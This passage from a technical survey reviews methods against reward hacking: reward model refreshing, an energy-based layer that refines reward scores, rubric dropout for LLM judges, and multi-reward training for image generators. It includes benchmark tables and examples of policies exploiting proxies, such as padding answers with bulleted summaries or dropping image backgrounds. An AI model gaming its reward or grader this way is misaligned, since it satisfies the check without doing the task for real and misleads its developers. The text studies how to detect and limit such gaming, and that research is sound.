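The dialogue figures are length-controlled win rates, while the summary figures are ordinary win rates. Retraining the scoring layer improved dialogue slightly but clearly worsened summaries. The reward model's own labels cannot correct an exploit that it already scores highly, so the case for refreshing a reward model depends mostly on labels from another source. R2M's gains show that new information about the policy can help even without such labels.

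### An energy function over possible scores

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores afterwards. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* adds a small network, less than 3 per cent of the reward model's size, that judges whether a score is plausible for a given response. Its inputs are e, the hidden state from which the reward model computes its score, and r, a possible score. It defines a probability distribution over scores:

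p(r | e) = exp(f(e, r)) / Z(e)

The energy is the negative of f, so a plausible combination of hidden state and score has low energy. This EBM models which scores usually go with a given kind of response, whereas the EBMs described earlier model which responses are common.

The training data are the reward model's own scores for the responses in its preference data. The method first discards the pairs that the reward model ranks in the wrong order, about a quarter of the total. For each remaining response, it adds a little noise to the score and mixes this noisy score with others drawn at random from around the original. The network learns to pick out the noisy score, a task that doesn't require computing Z. The added noise prevents the network from treating the reward model's score as exactly right.

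A program refines a new score by starting from the reward model's value and following the gradient of f with respect to r. Suppose the reward model gives a response 1.9, but scores near 0.8 are more typical for similar hidden states, and f(e, r) = −(r − 0.8)². With a step size of 0.1, the score moves from 1.9 to 1.68, then to 1.50, and settles at 0.8. If the original score is outside the range −2 to 2, the program instead starts from a random value within that range.

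On a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, the scores refined by the energy layer had an average accuracy of 46.0 per cent, compared with 42.7 per cent for the original reward model. Ensembles using the mean, worst-case and variance-penalised rules all did worse than the single original model, scoring between 41.1 and 41.9 per cent. The energy layer helped most in choosing the more harmless of two responses, where it raised accuracy from 52.1 to 58.1 per cent. In best-of-n tests of helpfulness, it raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

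The paper also reports that the refined scores delayed reward hacking during reinforcement learning. They are unlikely to prevent it, because the layer learns from the original reward model's scores. If that model consistently overrates long answers, the layer will treat high scores for long answers as plausible. Discarding misranked pairs removes this bias only where it reversed a labeller's choice. The training data also contains no outputs from an optimised policy, so training never lowers the score of an exploit that the policy has found.

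### Changing the rubric at every step

When a language model scores responses against a rubric, the same criteria usually apply at every training step. A policy can learn to satisfy a criterion such as "well organised" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) tries to prevent this by removing some criteria at random.

In its base medical run, described earlier, the gold score of a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240, while the proxy score climbed to 72 per cent. The gold judge was a stronger language model from another developer. It cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, so the team ran it only every 20 steps.

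With dropout, the program removes a random fraction of each rubric's criteria at every step and computes the reward from the rest. All responses to the same prompt lose the same criteria so that their scores stay comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in a single call, so dropout requires no extra judging.

Removing criteria at random does not change which responses do better on average, but it makes some advantages less reliable than others. Suppose two responses each beat their group's average by 1 point on the full rubric, the first by gaining the whole point on one criterion and the second by gaining 0.1 on each of ten. If the program drops each criterion with probability one half, both have an average advantage of 0.5. The first response's advantage is either 1 or 0 at any given step, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's standard deviation is 0.16. Training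 should therefore reinforce broad improvements more steadily than tricks that satisfy a single criterion, although the paper presents this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

The table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, after most of the decline.

| Task and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8 billion parameters | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
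| Medical, 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Medical, 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

The improvements were greatest on criteria that require specific content. When half the criteria were dropped, the largest science policy's pass rate on criteria that require comparisons rose from 42 to 56 per cent. The largest medical policy's pass rate on communication criteria hardly changed.

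Dropout had much less effect on the peak. On the medical task, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 per cent without dropout and 31.5 per cent with half the criteria dropped. A developer who could use the gold judge could stop the ordinary run at its peak and do slightly better than the late average with dropout. Dropout is more useful when the developer cannot tell where the peak is, but it does not remove the decline. On the science task, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter policy fell by 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. These results come from single runs.

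Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered every aspect of quality. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses also lowered the late medical score, from 28.2 to 27.0 per cent. This may be because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all reward clear structure and the program drops each with probability one half, it drops all three only one time in eight. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the reward for structure disappears half the time. It improved the late gold score further on both tasks and at every model size. Neither version can correct a judge that is too generous on every criterion, because the remaining criteria will have the same error.

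### Uncertainty penalties and several rewards for images

Image generators exploit learned scores in similar ways, and some of the same remedies apply. GARDO, a method described by Liu and colleagues, penalises only images whose reward is highly uncertain. It also moves the reference model gradually towards the current generator and rewards variety. Penalising only the most uncertain images fits the finding that disagreement between reward models was informative only when it was high. But the penalty doesn't affect images whose scores are too high but have low uncertainty, and a moving reference lets the generator drift further from the original.

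A developer can also train on several rewards that measure different things. The members of an ensemble all estimate the same quality, so they can all miss the same flaws, whereas a check on an image's contents and a model of human taste are less likely to. Liang and colleagues trained a generator on GenEval, which checks whether an image's composition matches the prompt. The generator drew the right objects but left out or simplified the backgrounds, which GenEval does not score. Adding a human-preference score, HPS, restored richer scenes because empty backgrounds now lowered the reward.

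The rewards need comparable scales. If one varies by 1 point between images and another by 0.1, an unweighted sum will mostly follow the first. Multi-GRPO, a method from Liu and colleagues, standardises each reward within a group of images before adding the rewards together. Liang and colleagues instead train a separate output layer to predict each reward.

Each additional reward also reduces progress on the others. After 300 iterations of training on each reward separately, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 0.976 on GenEval and 0.364 on HPS. Training on both plus a third reward, which scores how well the image matches the text, gave 0.924 and 0.313. Part of that loss may be desirable, since some of the single-reward gains came from shortcuts.

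Combining rewards made the exploitation less severe and delayed it, but did not prevent it. A second reward removes the incentive for the faults it penalises, but the generator can still exploit faults that none of the rewards measure.
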